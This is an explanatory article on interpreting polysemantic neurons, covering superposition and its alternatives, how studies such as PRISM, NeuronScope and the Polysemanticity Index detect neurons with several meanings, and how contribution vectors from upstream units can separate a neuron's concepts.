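# Using neighbouring units to interpret neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts

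## Neurons with several meanings, and which units count as their neighbours

An artificial neural network computes its output with many small units called neurons. Each neuron produces one number for a given input, and a high number often coincides with something a person can name, such as a curve in an image or a passage of Python code. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, often start by hoping to write down what each neuron's number stands for. This is difficult because many neurons respond strongly to two or more unrelated things. When such a neuron is active, its activity alone does not show which of those things is in the input. Other units can help determine this, but how much they help depends on why the neuron has several meanings and which units one compares it with.

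### The parts of a network

A neuron takes the outputs of other units, multiplies each by a weight (a number learned in training), adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The function's output is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. A layer is a group of neurons that do this in parallel on the same inputs.

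Most current language models are transformers. For each token (a word or a piece of one) a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from the stream and adds its own output back into it. The neurons sit in the so-called MLP layers. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give the formula for what one such layer does to the stream h. In slightly simplified notation:

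h′ = h + V σ(W γ(h) + b) + c

Here γ rescales the stream, b and c are constants, σ is the non-linear function, and the neurons are the entries of σ(…). Each row of W holds one neuron's incoming weights, and each column of V holds one neuron's outgoing weights, the amounts it adds to the entries of the stream when active. Gurnee and colleagues do not count the entries of the residual stream as neurons, because layers read and write the stream through linear maps, so one could rotate its axes, adjust the weights to match, and expect the model to work as before. The non-linear function applies to each neuron separately, which is some reason to think that a neuron is a meaningful unit. To test this, they compared the 50 most predictive neurons in a layer with the 50 most predictive of a set of random mixtures of neurons. The single neurons were better at recognising compound words.

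Ablating a unit means switching it off, or holding it at a fixed value, and seeing how the network's output changes. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes setting the activation to zero. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) instead replaces it with the neuron's average activation over a dataset, which gives later layers a more typical input.

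A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that learns to represent a layer's activity with a few active features from a large learned set. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. It is still reasonable to study the neurons themselves. Ait Hou and Hwa found that between 18% and 36% of the features active for ambiguous words did not separate the words' senses, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs".

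### Polysemantic, monosemantic and faceted neurons

The standard example of a neuron with several meanings comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image-classification network InceptionV1. One neuron in the network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues examined it with feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step to excite a neuron as much as possible. The resulting images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

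*What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that researchers tested whether neurons that respond to cats and cars track a property the two share, and found that the neurons responded only to cats and cars. The explainer uses sleekness as an example of such a property. A neuron that tracked sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets.

A polysemantic neuron activates strongly for two or more unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron activates strongly for only one. Gurnee and colleagues add an intermediate case, the faceted neuron, which activates for different things that share a meaning. They contrast a cutlery neuron, which responds to knives, forks and spoons, with a polysemantic neuron that responds to dice and poetry. Earlier usage did not separate faceted from polysemantic neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope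 Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemantic neurons to 2016 work by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons. Olah and colleagues still treat polysemantic neurons as a special case of multifaceted neurons, a category that also includes a neuron that responds to dog heads whether they face left or right.

The distinction depends on "shared meaning", which has no agreed formal test. Gurnee and colleagues call their definition subjective. As a working rule, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) labels a neuron's behaviour at every level of activation, weak as well as strong, and counts the neuron as non-polysemantic only if all the labels are related. This makes the check more thorough, but someone still has to judge whether the labels are related. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) computes a number from the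 spatial clustering of the inputs that activate a neuron, and presents it as a proxy.

The judge can count too many meanings or too few. A comment under a 2024 forum post on polysemanticity imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a unit that tracks entropy. Because the unit responds both to warmth and to two gases mixing, the researcher labels it polysemantic, although it has one meaning that the researcher doesn't know. Ait Hou and Hwa found a more ordinary version of this mistake in language models. A neuron that is active for both the financial "bank" and the river "bank" may just respond to the word. They compared pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning with pairs that shared a meaning but not the word. In all nine models they tried, the shared word produced more overlap in neuron activity. Among pairs of inputs that activated neurons with a polysemantic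 score, about 57% shared a word form. They chose ambiguous words deliberately, so this figure does not apply to neurons in general.

For the same reason, nobody has a firm count of polysemantic neurons. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, the post that drew the entropy comment, cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to describe the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The short descriptions captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. This shows that neurons with a simple meaning are scarce, but not how many of the others have several clear meanings, because some may have no describable pattern and others may just have been described badly.

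### Superposition

The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, although no definition is generally accepted. For most purposes, "feature" and "concept" are interchangeable. Under the superposition hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity, meaning fixed proportions of activation across its neurons, and the layer represents more features than it has neurons. The directions therefore have to overlap, and some neurons have to contribute to several features.

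For example, suppose a layer has four neurons, and each feature switches on exactly two of them. Four neurons make six pairs, so the layer can represent six features. Neuron 1 belongs to three of the pairs, so its activity alone leaves three possible features. If neuron 2 is also active, only the feature on pair (1, 2) remains. A later layer can detect that feature by adding the activations of neurons 1 and 2 and applying a threshold of 1.5, because the sum is 2 when the feature is present and at most 1 when any other single feature is. The scheme fails when features occur together. If the features on pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) are both present, all four neurons are active, and the features on (1, 3) and (2, 4) would produce the same activations.

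Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for many more features with little interference. According to Chan, the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition also depends on few features being present at once. Gurnee and colleagues explain that if two unrelated features each occur with probability p, the benefit of representing either one is proportional to p, while the chance that they collide is p². Two features that each occur once in a thousand inputs therefore collide once in a million. Specific word sequences are the extreme case, since "social security" and "prime factors" cannot both end at the same token. Gurnee and colleagues found such sequences spread over small sets of polysemantic neurons in the early layers of the language models they studied.

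Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer spreads this car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of keeping it in a neuron of its own. Since the network already had a separate car signal, this suggests that the mixing saves neurons and that detecting cars doesn't require it. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together.

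In this case other units are useful, since the layer's remaining neurons hold the information needed to tell which of the neuron's meanings applies. But superposition does not guarantee that. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, with no other neuron representing either feature. The residual stream already encodes whether the text is code or a novel, and later layers can combine that information with the neuron's activation. A researcher who compared only those 100 neurons with each other would miss this information, but would have a good chance of finding it by examining their inputs.

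### Causes other than superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, even though superposition implies polysemantic neurons. Chan describes three other possible explanations for polysemanticity, and what we can learn from other units differs a good deal among them.

A layer may have enough neurons for all its features and still not give each feature its own neuron. Suppose one neuron's activation is A + B and another's is A + 2B, where A and B are the strengths of two features. Both neurons look polysemantic, but each supplies the information needed to interpret the other. Subtracting the first activation from the second gives B exactly, and subtracting B from the first then gives A. This is a fixed change of coordinates, which could not recover every feature exactly under superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

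Chan gives several reasons other than superposition why a network's neurons might mix features. Training may settle on a solution that works well but mixes features by accident, which he thinks is among the most likely alternatives to superposition. He saw this happen in small networks whose tasks had a perfect solution with one feature per neuron. The computation itself may also require mixing. To multiply x by y, a network can use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, and it will then contain neurons that respond when either x or y is large. Finally, two features may be so correlated in the training data that the network stores one weighted blend of them. If one neuron carries the blend and no other neuron in the layer carries either feature, the two can't be told apart from that layer, and an investigator has to examine the units before it.

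The network may also represent features non-linearly, so that a direction of activity does not have one fixed meaning. The *Polytope Lens* work scaled all the activations of one InceptionV1 layer up or down by the same factor. If features were represented linearly, this should only make them stronger or weaker, but in some cases it changed the label, for example from a cougar to a fire screen. Nanda's glossary gives a simpler illustration, in which a value of 0.4 along some direction means one feature, 0.6 another and 1.0 a third. In that code, the neuron's own activation is enough to identify the feature, as long as it is not treated as merely on or off. In other non-linear codes, the neighbours' activations contain the missing information, but no weighted sum of them will extract it. Chan expects networks to have some non-linear representations, but doubts that they explain much of the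 behaviour, given how well linear methods work.

The remaining possibility is a compositional code without features in any useful sense. Ten neurons that are each on or off can give each of 1,024 inputs its own pattern, like the digits of a binary number. Each neuron is then on for half of the inputs, and those inputs may have nothing in common. The ten neurons together identify the input, but comparing them would not reveal a meaning for any one of them. Chan considers the known mathematical constructions of this kind too extreme for ordinary training to produce, but he leaves the possibility open for networks that memorise large amounts of data that has little pattern.

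He also says that he has no demonstration of polysemantic neurons without superposition in a real model, and that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers see. A reasonable starting assumption is therefore that the activations of the whole layer can show which of a neuron's concepts is present. For any particular neuron, this is still a guess that needs testing.

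### Five senses of "neighbour"

The target neuron is the neuron whose meaning is in question. A neighbouring unit is one that researchers compare with the target neuron because the two are related in some way. Researchers use at least five such relations, and a unit can be a neighbour under one relation but not under the others.

Upstream units are those in earlier layers that feed the target neuron. In InceptionV1, for example, curve detectors get most of their input from cruder curve and line detectors in the layer before, and Olah and colleagues could see the curve's shape in the connecting weights. In a transformer, the upstream unit can be many layers away, because what it adds to the residual stream stays available to every later layer. If we ignore the rescaling, the strength of the direct link is the dot product of the earlier neuron's column of V with the target neuron's row of W.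 The earlier neuron's contribution on a given input also depends on its activation.

Downstream units are later units that use the target neuron's output, and Olah and colleagues call them its clients. Curve detectors have clients that detect circles and spirals, which is independent evidence that the detectors respond to curves. This evidence is harder to interpret for a polysemantic neuron, because a client may depend on only one of the neuron's meanings and have other inputs that screen out the rest.

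Units can also be neighbours because their activity rises and falls together over the same inputs, which can be measured in several ways. Having similar weights is a different kind of similarity. Two neurons in a transformer may read from nearly the same direction of the residual stream, write to nearly the same direction, or both. Curve detectors again show why activity and weights should be compared separately. They come in families whose members detect the same curve at different orientations, with weights that are roughly rotated copies of each other. As an image is rotated, one member gradually stops responding and the next becomes active. Members at very different orientations therefore have closely related weights but dissimilar activity.

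Finally, the target neuron may have a counterpart in another trained network. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image networks with different designs. They suspected that many features recur in this way, a hypothesis they call universality, but described their evidence for it as anecdotal. They also cautioned that a detector of fur texture in one network and a detector of dog bodies in another could be highly correlated yet importantly different features.

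### Why numbering is not one of them

Software stores a layer's neurons in a numbered list, but their order is arbitrary, so neuron 1,501 is no more likely than any other to help interpret neuron 1,500. We can swap two neurons in the formula for an MLP layer by exchanging their rows in W, their constants in b and their columns in V. Each neuron keeps all its incoming and outgoing weights, and the layer's output stays the same because it is a sum over neurons, which does not depend on the order of its terms.

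The same holds for any reordering. Write it as a permutation matrix P, a matrix that shuffles the entries of a list, and write x for the rescaled stream γ(h). The renumbered layer has weights PW, constants Pb and outgoing weights VPᵀ. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, shuffling before it is the same as shuffling after it, and so

VPᵀ σ(PWx + Pb) = VPᵀP σ(Wx + b) = V σ(Wx + b),

since PᵀP changes nothing. A layer of 3,072 neurons, the size in the smallest GPT-2, can have its list in 3,072 × 3,071 × … × 1 different orders, and the network computes the same function in every one of them. Ordinary training gives no reason to prefer any of these orders either, since it starts from independent random weights and follows the same update rule for every neuron.

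Moving P through σ works for shuffles but generally fails for rotations, which would blend several neurons into one before the non-linear function acts. A layer's set of neurons is therefore a real property of the network, but their order is arbitrary. Image networks such as InceptionV1 apply each neuron's weights at every position in the image, so whether two activations come from adjacent positions is meaningful. A neuron's number in the list is still as arbitrary as in a transformer.

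The exception is a network trained to have a spatial layout. Its designers give every neuron a position, usually on a grid, and add a term to the training objective that depends on distance, such as one that rewards nearby neurons for responding alike. The neurons can still be stored in any order without changing the output, as long as each keeps its grid position. But the distance between two neurons on the grid is evidence of how similar they are, because training tied similarity to distance.

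## Checking that a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts

Other units can help to separate a neuron's concepts only if the neuron has more than one, so a researcher has to check this first. The researcher chooses a probing set, which is the collection of inputs on which to examine the neuron, and records the neuron's activation on each input. The researcher then draws examples from the whole range of activation, weak as well as strong, and sorts them into input groups, which are clusters of inputs that seem to activate the neuron for the same reason. Finally, the researcher compares the grouping with what chance would produce, because a clustering algorithm set to return five groups will return five for any data.

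A common shortcut is to read only the ten or twenty inputs that activate the neuron most. This can miss some of the neuron's concepts and suggest others that it doesn't respond to.

### One unit, four data sets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran into the second problem with BERT, an early transformer language model. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, passages from a question-answering data set based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each unit, they read the ten sentences in a source that activated it most. For unit 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about what a song means. The top sentences from the question-answering passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from the novels described someone taking an object out of a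 pocket or briefcase. Each of these three sources alone would have suggested a clear but different label.

Unit 221 was not unusual. Two annotators read lists of the top ten sentences for randomly chosen units, mixed with lists of random sentences, without knowing which was which. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists, compared with 14% of the random lists. Across the four sources, the average unit had 2.5 distinct patterns.

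Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to the data and how BERT arranges it. The four sources occupy separate regions of BERT's activity, so the top sentences from each source come from a different region. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences in a list often resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the unit. Differences between annotators also contributed. One found 27 patterns in 30 lists, and another found 30 in 52.

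The study uses "neuron" to mean one of the 768 entries of BERT's final hidden state. Under the definition used so far, this is an entry of the residual stream and not an MLP neuron, which has its own non-linear function, so it is not very surprising that random directions gave patterns as often as single units did (82% of lists). This result doesn't show that MLP neurons are no better than random mixtures. The warning about data still applies to MLP neurons, since any probing set covers only some of the inputs a network can receive.

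Sampling within each source and then checking which patterns recur is safer than pooling the sources into one large probing set. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a unit's ten highest activations in one source with its ten highest in another, the two ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the remaining cases, the ten highest activations across both sources would all have come from one of them.

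The researchers split each of the four sources into five bands of activation and counted how often common words appeared in each band. For 1.9% of unit-word pairs, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, in all four sources as activation rose. That is a small share, but chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of pairs in a single source and in almost none across all four.

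### How many examples to read

Suppose that a fraction p of a neuron's strong activations belong to a second concept, and a researcher reads n of those activations, drawn at random. The chance that none of them shows the second concept is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, then

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67 and 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

If a concept appears in 2% of examples, a sample of 20 will miss it about two times out of three, and a sample of 100 about one time in eight. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3 examples, or 149 in practice.

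One example is seldom enough to recognise a concept, though. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted something as a pattern only if at least three sentences shared it. With 149 examples, the chance of drawing three or more from the second concept is about 57%, and raising that chance to 95% takes 313 examples. If a concept accounts for a small fraction p of strong activations, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes roughly 3/p examples. A concept behind one strong activation in a thousand therefore requires about 3,000, which is more than most people would read for one neuron.

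These figures assume random draws, but the top 20 inputs are not a random draw. If the second concept activates the neuron only moderately, it may be missing even from the top 200. Sampling by bands of activation avoids this. If the researcher divides the strong activations into ten bands with equal numbers of inputs, and the second concept's 2% all fall into one band, the concept makes up 20% of that band. Twenty random examples from the band should include about four of the concept, and the chance that they include none is 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01. Four similar examples are also easier to notice among 20 than among 200.

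The fraction p depends on the probing set as well as the neuron. If 149 random examples all fit one concept, the researcher can be fairly confident that no other concept accounts for 2% or more of the strong activations in that set. If the set contains no computer code, p is zero for every concept that occurs only in code, and reading more examples from the set won't reveal whether the neuron responds to any of them.

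### Scoring the groups against chance

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a single score for how clearly a neuron's top inputs fall into separate, nameable groups. They tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each neuron, they collected the 50 image patches from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, that activated it most. They converted each patch into a list of 512 numbers with CLIP, a separate model that represents images and texts in the same space. They then clustered these lists into two to five groups, keeping the number of groups that gave the clearest separation.

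The index multiplies three scores. The separation score S is the average silhouette of the patches. If a is a patch's mean distance to the others in its own cluster, and b its mean distance to those in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart. The class score Q measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the photographs:

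Q = 2 I(y; l) / (H(y) + H(l)).

Here y is the list of class labels, l is the list of cluster assignments, I is the information they share, and H is the entropy of each. Q is 0 if the labels and clusters are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. The naming score D uses 1,602 short text prompts made from the class names and 67 general concepts. For each cluster, Gupta and Kumar measured the similarity between the cluster's average and its best-matching prompt, then subtracted the average's similarity to the second-best prompt. D is the mean of these differences, so it is high when each cluster has one obvious name.

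All three scores can be above zero by chance. Gupta and Kumar therefore recomputed each one 20 times on data from which they meant to have removed the structure in question. They call the distribution of these values the null. A score that lies z standard deviations above the mean of its null becomes 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.5 at chance level and approaches 1 for strong evidence. The Polysemanticity Index (PSI) is the product

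PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂,

where the hats mark the calibrated scores. A neuron at chance level on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125, and one that is two standard deviations above chance on all three gets about 0.68. Because the scores multiply, strong separation cannot make up for clusters that match no class or have no clear name.

Each score needs a null that removes the structure it measures. For Q, Gupta and Kumar did this by shuffling the cluster assignments among the patches. For S, they rotated all the patch representations together, which leaves every distance unchanged, and the silhouette depends only on distances. The rotated data should therefore give the same S as the real data, apart from small differences in how the clustering algorithm starts, and Ŝ should be close to 0.5 for every neuron. But they report that Ŝ alone perfectly separated real neurons in the network's last block, layer4,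 from null ones. The null as they describe it can't produce this result. Shuffling each of the representation's 512 numbers separately among the patches would break up the clusters and allow a fair comparison.

They report the separation as an AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real neuron scores higher than a randomly chosen null one. The full index reaches 0.987 in layer4 and 0.940 in layer3, the block before it. Q alone reaches 0.934 and 0.890, which is good evidence that the clusters are related to the photographs' classes, but weaker evidence that the neuron has unrelated meanings. A neuron that detects dogs could have one cluster for each of several breeds, and Q would be high. D doesn't fully correct for this, because it measures whether each cluster has a clear name and doesn't compare the names of different clusters. It does seem to help in some cases. One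 layer4 neuron that responds to dog faces got a lower PSI because its clusters, which differed in pose, had low D. The patches for a neuron with a high PSI were split about 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage.

Neuron rankings are also unstable. Rankings based on 40 patches per neuron correlated at only 0.42 with rankings based on 50. When Gupta and Kumar replaced CLIP's text encoder with another version, the old and new D scores of 200 neurons correlated at about 0.21. PSI may be useful for picking out neurons to examine by hand, but a neuron's exact score means little.

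Gupta and Kumar edited images to test whether the clusters contain what activates the neuron. For each of ten layer4 neurons with high PSI, they replaced the image patch that activated it most. A patch from the same cluster raised activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's usual range, while a patch from an unrelated neuron's top examples lowered it. Pasting a same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image barely changed activation at the original position, and edits to other regions did not produce the increase either.

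This is good evidence that the content of a cluster activates the neuron. It is less clear that the neuron responds to two concepts, because a patch from its other cluster also lowered activation. If the neuron responds to both concepts, that patch should have kept it active, since it came from the neuron's 50 strongest responses. Perhaps the patch activates the neuron only in its original surroundings, or the second cluster activates the neuron less strongly. A better test would be to paste patches from each cluster in turn into a neutral image.

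Gupta and Kumar also found that PSI rises with depth. The median neuron in layer4 scored higher than three quarters of the neurons in layer3. High-scoring layer3 neurons responded to textures and simple shapes, such as stripes and arches, while those in layer4 responded to objects and their parts, such as dog faces and car wheels. They conclude that polysemanticity emerges with depth. But two of the three scores depend on object classes and their names, which fit the later layers better. A layer3 neuron that mixed two textures would get a low Q, since both textures occur in many classes. PSI may therefore rise because meanings become easier to name, not because neurons acquire more of them.

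### Formulas for a neuron's meaning

Clustering does not show whether a neuron's groups share a meaning. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, address this by describing each neuron with a logical formula. They built on Network Dissection, an older method that gives a neuron the one label that fits it best. It needs images in which people have marked every pixel with concepts such as "water" or "blue". It treats the neuron as on wherever its activation is in the top 0.5%, and scores each concept by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels where the neuron is on and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

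Mu and Andreas allowed the label to be a combination of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. There are too many combinations to try them all, so they used a beam search, which starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each by one concept in every possible way, keeps the ten best results and repeats. They applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes, with 1,105 concepts to choose from. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron that Network Dissection labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

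A formula's structure can suggest whether the neuron has one meaning. "(Water OR river) AND NOT blue" describes a narrower version of a single concept, whereas unrelated concepts joined by OR suggest a mixture. But the search only maximises overlap, so a person still has to judge the result. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand and classed 31% as polysemantic. In 28 of the others, the words in the formula seemed unrelated, but the images had something in common. For example, a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responded to vertical rails, for which the data set had no label. If they had judged by the words alone, they would have classed about 53% of the sample as polysemantic.

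Labels can also make a neuron look more unified than it is. The same work describes a neuron as gender-sensitive in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, because the neuron tends to be active when "man" occurs in the first sentence but not in the second. However, the neuron's formula also includes "eating" and "dancing".

An average IoU of 0.099 means that the formula and the neuron's active region overlap in only about a tenth of the area they cover together, so much of each neuron's behaviour remains unexplained, even in the top 0.5% of activations. The later clustered version of the method labels every level of activation, not just the strongest, but still depends on the available concepts.

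### Written labels

Language models can write labels without a fixed list of concepts. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation of each GPT-2 neuron, and Chan cites these explanations. They scored each explanation by having a model predict the neuron's activations from it alone, then comparing the predictions with the real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI, where the team worked, acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even the most confident explanations have high error rates and little or no causal effect.

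A single explanation doesn't describe a polysemantic neuron well, as OpenAI noted. Even neurons that seem to fit one explanation need checking. OpenAI listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues found in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) that it responds to quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

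The PRISM method gives each neuron five labels. It takes 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of the neuron's activations and uses a separate language model to represent each excerpt as a list of numbers. It then clusters the excerpts into five groups, and Gemini 1.5 Pro labels each group from its 20 excerpts with the highest activation. The average similarity between the five labels is the neuron's polysemanticity score, and a low score suggests that the neuron responds to several concepts.

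To test a label, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it and compared the neuron's activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The AUROC is then the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a random one, and 0.5 is chance. They did this for about 60 neurons or SAE features in each of four models:

| Labels | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE features | Gemma SAE features |
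|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, mean of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Best single-label method | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The best single-label method for GPT-2 XL is that of Bills and colleagues. Comparing it with PRISM's best label favours PRISM, which has five attempts where the other methods have one. The June 2025 version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* includes a control that gives each GPT-2 XL neuron five labels written for other neurons. The best of the five scored 0.65 on average. Measured against this control, PRISM's improvement is from 0.65 to 0.85, which is substantial but much smaller than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

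In Llama, PRISM's labels score 0.52 on average, barely above chance, which makes the polysemanticity score hard to interpret. The five labels of a Llama neuron were often almost as dissimilar as randomly chosen labels. Kopf and colleagues take this as a sign of diverse concepts, but wrong labels would also be dissimilar. The researchers also compared the polysemanticity score with the judgements of seven people and found good agreement, but on only eight features. Unlike Gupta and Kumar, they found no consistent trend with depth.

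PRISM's sample of 1,000 excerpts is large enough to contain rare concepts. A second concept that makes up 2% of the sample would have about 20 excerpts. But with only five clusters, those 20 may be grouped into a larger one, and Gemini may miss them because it sees only the 20 most active excerpts in each cluster. Labels for weak activations also need more checking than labels for strong ones. When Kopf and colleagues drew excerpts from the lowest quarter of GPT-2 XL's activations, the best of five labels scored 0.69, only slightly above the 0.65 for labels taken from other neurons.

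In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026), GPT-4o first writes broad explanations of a neuron's top examples, then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the # symbol in comments". A clustering step groups similar conditions and picks one to represent each group. GPT-4o then revises each representative condition up to five times, proposing eight versions each time. Another model predicts the neuron's activations from each version, and the method keeps the version whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

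Liu and colleagues tested 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. The average correlation across layers ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.55 to 0.66 for Gemma 2 2B, and 0.56 to 0.59 for Qwen3 4B. The baseline, which was the same system without the revision step, scored about 0.05 to 0.10 lower in every layer. This shows that revision helps, although some of the gain may come simply from choosing the best of up to 40 candidates by the same kind of score. The results don't show that NeuronScope labels neurons better than other methods do, because the comparison with an outside method only places descriptions side by side, without scoring them.

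They count 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama and 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two models. These counts are probably too high for ordinary neurons, since the sample consists of the neurons that were active most often. The method also counts every group of conditions as a separate concept. For one Llama neuron, the three concepts counted are the town name "Rolla", names of towns known for an institution or event, and names of towns anywhere in the world. These are broader and narrower versions of one concept, so the neuron is at most faceted.

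PSI, PRISM and NeuronScope use an outside model to measure how similar patches, excerpts or conditions are. This model may represent inputs as similar when they activate the target neuron for different reasons, or as different when they activate it for the same reason. Grouping inputs by how much each upstream unit adds to the neuron's activation doesn't require an outside model, because it uses the network's own computation.

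## Separating a neuron's concepts by the units that feed it

A neuron sums the contributions of upstream units, so a researcher can see which units its activation came from on each input. If a neuron responds to both dogs and violins, units that detect fur may supply most of its activation on a picture of a dog, and units that detect strings may supply most of it on a picture of a violin. The methods in this section all assume that when two concepts activate the same neuron, they do so through different upstream units. A researcher can then sort the inputs that activate the neuron by which upstream units supplied the activation.

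Different concepts do not always reach a neuron through different upstream units. If an upstream unit already responds to both dogs and violins, it may supply the activation in both cases, and then the two kinds of input can't be told apart by their source. A single concept can also arrive by several routes. A neuron that responds to dog heads may get its input from one set of units when the head faces left and from another set when it faces right. Inputs with different sources are therefore only candidates for different concepts, and someone still has to inspect them to see whether the concepts differ.

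### Contribution vectors

Write w for a neuron's incoming weights and q for the activations of its upstream units on one input. The contribution vector is

c = w ⊙ q,

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Each entry is the amount that one upstream unit adds to the neuron's sum.

Researchers usually compare two contribution vectors by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the upstream units contribute in the same proportions in both vectors, even if the overall strength differs, and 0 if the vectors share no contributing units.

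Suppose a neuron has four upstream units with weights (2, 1.5, 1, 0.5) and a constant of zero. A dog picture produces the upstream activations (1, 0, 1, 0), and a violin picture produces (0, 2, 1, 0). The contribution vectors are then

dog: (2, 0, 1, 0), which adds up to 3;

violin: (0, 3, 1, 0), which adds up to 4.

The totals are too close to show which concept is present, but they come mainly from different upstream units. The first unit supplies two thirds of the dog's total, and the second supplies three quarters of the violin's. The cosine similarity of the two contribution vectors is 1/(√5 × √10) ≈ 0.14. It is about 0.32 for the upstream activations alone, so in this case multiplying by the weights makes the two inputs easier to separate.

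The next step is to divide the neuron into two subunits, one for each concept. The dog subunit takes the whole of the first weight and the violin subunit takes the whole of the second. They share the other two weights equally, which gives the dog subunit the weights (2, 0, 0.5, 0.25) and the violin subunit (0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.25). Their values on the two pictures are:

| | Dog picture | Violin picture |
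|---|---|---|
| Dog subunit | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Violin subunit | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 |

The two lists of weights add up to the original list, so the subunits' values add up to the original neuron's value on every input, including pictures that show neither a dog nor a violin. The addition has to come before the non-linear function. For example, if the subunits have the values 3 and −1, the original neuron's activation is 2, but applying ReLU to each subunit first would give a total of 3.

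Any other division of the weights would also preserve the output exactly, because the parts add up to the original weights. For example, the lists (2, 1.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) give 2 and 1 for the dog, and 3 and 1 for the violin, so the first subunit is as polysemantic as the neuron was. Preserving the output is therefore no evidence that a split separates the concepts.

### Sorting a neuron's inputs

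The simplest use of contribution vectors is to sort a neuron's inputs without changing the neuron. Alex Foote does this for GPT-2 Small in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, which calls the contribution vector a "neuron embedding". Foote ran 10,000 texts through the model and, for each neuron, kept up to the first 100 that reached at least 75% of its highest known activation. Taking the first 100 instead of the top 100 gives more variety below the maximum. In each text, Foote computed the contribution vector at the token that activated the neuron most.

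The distance between two examples is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their contribution vectors. Foote grouped the examples by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each example in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. Foote stopped merging at a distance of 0.5, so a neuron whose examples are all similar gets one cluster. One neuron in the seventh of the model's 12 layers got six. Two of these concerned numbers of events, so the six clusters probably don't represent six unrelated concepts.

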